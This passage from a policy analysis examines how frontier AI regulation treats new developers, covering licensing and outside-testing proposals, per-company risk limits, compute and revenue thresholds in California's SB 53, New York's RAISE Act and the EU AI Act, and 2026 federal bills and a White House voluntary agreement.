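The strictest condition on entry is a licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that governments approve frontier models in advance and that an international agency certify each country's rules. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The paper also suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models in one joint project, which would go much further than controlling entry.

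Checks on new airlines could not show how well their staff would work together in daily flying, but AI regulators can test a finished model for dangerous capabilities before the public uses it. They can't do this when a company is founded, so a licence should apply to a training run or a release. Testing before release would still miss accidents that happen while the developer's own staff are using the model.

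Governments could require outside testing without requiring developers to hold a licence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants independent assessors to have the same access as employees and to estimate each company's risk over a coming period. The government would set a limit, for example a 1% chance of catastrophe per company per month. This would allow companies to move quickly when they have good evidence of safety. But the estimates would be partly a matter of opinion, companies would lobby the assessors, and a government could use the process to punish a developer it dislikes.

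A limit for each company also allows more total risk as companies enter. Three developers at exactly 1% a month have a combined chance of about 42% over eighteen months, and four have about 52%. To keep the total at 42% with four developers, the regulator would have to lower everyone's limit to about 0.75%. Each newcomer would then reduce the incumbents' limits, giving incumbents a strong reason to lobby against entry.

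Testing costs are probably not a serious barrier to entry at the frontier. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimates that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that five to ten American firms build them. If outside testing cost $5 million, it would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million project. The same $5 million would be a quarter of the funds of a start-up with $20 million, so the testing requirement should not extend to companies that build ordinary products on other developers' models.

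Probation for AI developers would need a different design from probation for trucking companies, which has a still unknown effect on crashes. An AI product can gain millions of users within weeks, so eighteen months of occasional audits could miss the whole period of rapid growth. A regulator could instead limit how many people may use a new developer's model, or how large its next training run may be, until the developer passes an outside test and an incident drill. Nobody has tried this with AI, but it would deal with the problem ValuJet's inspectors faced, a company growing faster than its routines.

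Shared safety tools would help newcomers directly. The AI Futures Project suggests that developers spend a minimum share of their computing on safety research, starting at about 5% and perhaps rising to 25%, and publish the results and most of the code. A new company could then start with good tests instead of inventing its own. Publication also discourages companies from passing off ordinary product research as safety work, since rivals could use it too. But in Gan's model, developers respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit.

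### Which developers the laws cover

Three sets of rules now apply to frontier developers or soon will. They measure a model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

| Law | Applies from | Models covered | Does revenue matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Yes, the heaviest duties start above $500 million a year |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Yes, the same threshold |
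| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Basic duties from about 10²³ operations, heavier ones above 10²⁵ | No |

None of these laws mentions a company's age, but a revenue threshold works much like an exemption for young companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law defines any company that trains a covered model as a frontier developer, and those with revenue above $500 million as "large frontier developers." Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, says smaller frontier developers must still publish a transparency report on each model. According to PolicyRisk, this report covers basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Only large developers must add their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

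Safe Superintelligence, for example, had no revenue in July 2026, so it could spend billions of dollars training a model with far more than 10²⁶ operations without having to publish a safety framework. The threshold also takes effect with a delay because it is based on revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that earned its first $600 million in 2027 would not become a large developer until 2028.

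A new AI unit inside an old company gets no such grace period. Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), which gives the text of the law, includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, in the threshold, so xAI's revenue is combined with SpaceX's. An independent start-up has the lighter duties, and it has no parent to supply lawyers and security staff.

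The first version of New York's RAISE Act applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. That version would have covered a well-funded start-up with no sales. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the final version instead adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

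The compute threshold may leave a larger gap. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published in December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic has trained even one model above the threshold, it is still a frontier developer under California's law. A new company that trained only models below the threshold would have no duties under either state's law, even if its models were among the best in the world.

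Brookings, a research institute in Washington, estimates that California's heaviest duties apply to about five to eight companies. Anthropic is the youngest of the five it names.

Of the three laws, Europe's is the least likely to exempt a young company at the frontier. Its threshold for heavier duties is ten times lower, so it would cover a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations regardless of its developer's revenue. Developers of such models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold if it is capable or widely used enough.

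Any fixed threshold will go out of date. If the computing needed for the same result halved each year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and the state laws would no longer cover it even though it was no safer. LawAI, a legal research institute, prefers compute thresholds to ones based on the developer, but says that regulators must be able to update them quickly. A rule could also combine criteria, applying to any developer that spends more than $100 million a year on computing or whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. That would cover both rich newcomers and efficient ones.

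### Proposals in Washington

Congress has considered several bills that would replace the state laws, but none had become law by September 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, the youngest of the four.

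In July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits, risk frameworks and incident reports, with duties that vary with the developer's size. Franklin argued that Congress should not regulate every AI developer in the same way. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached a vote of the full House.

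Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that senators were working on a stronger draft that would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The power to block models could apply to a company founded last month as well as to Google, unless the final text exempts small developers.

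The White House chose a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan notes that the agreement has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI did not sign it. If Congress passes a law that sets its tiers by revenue and overrides the state laws, companies like these could have fewer duties than California gives them now.
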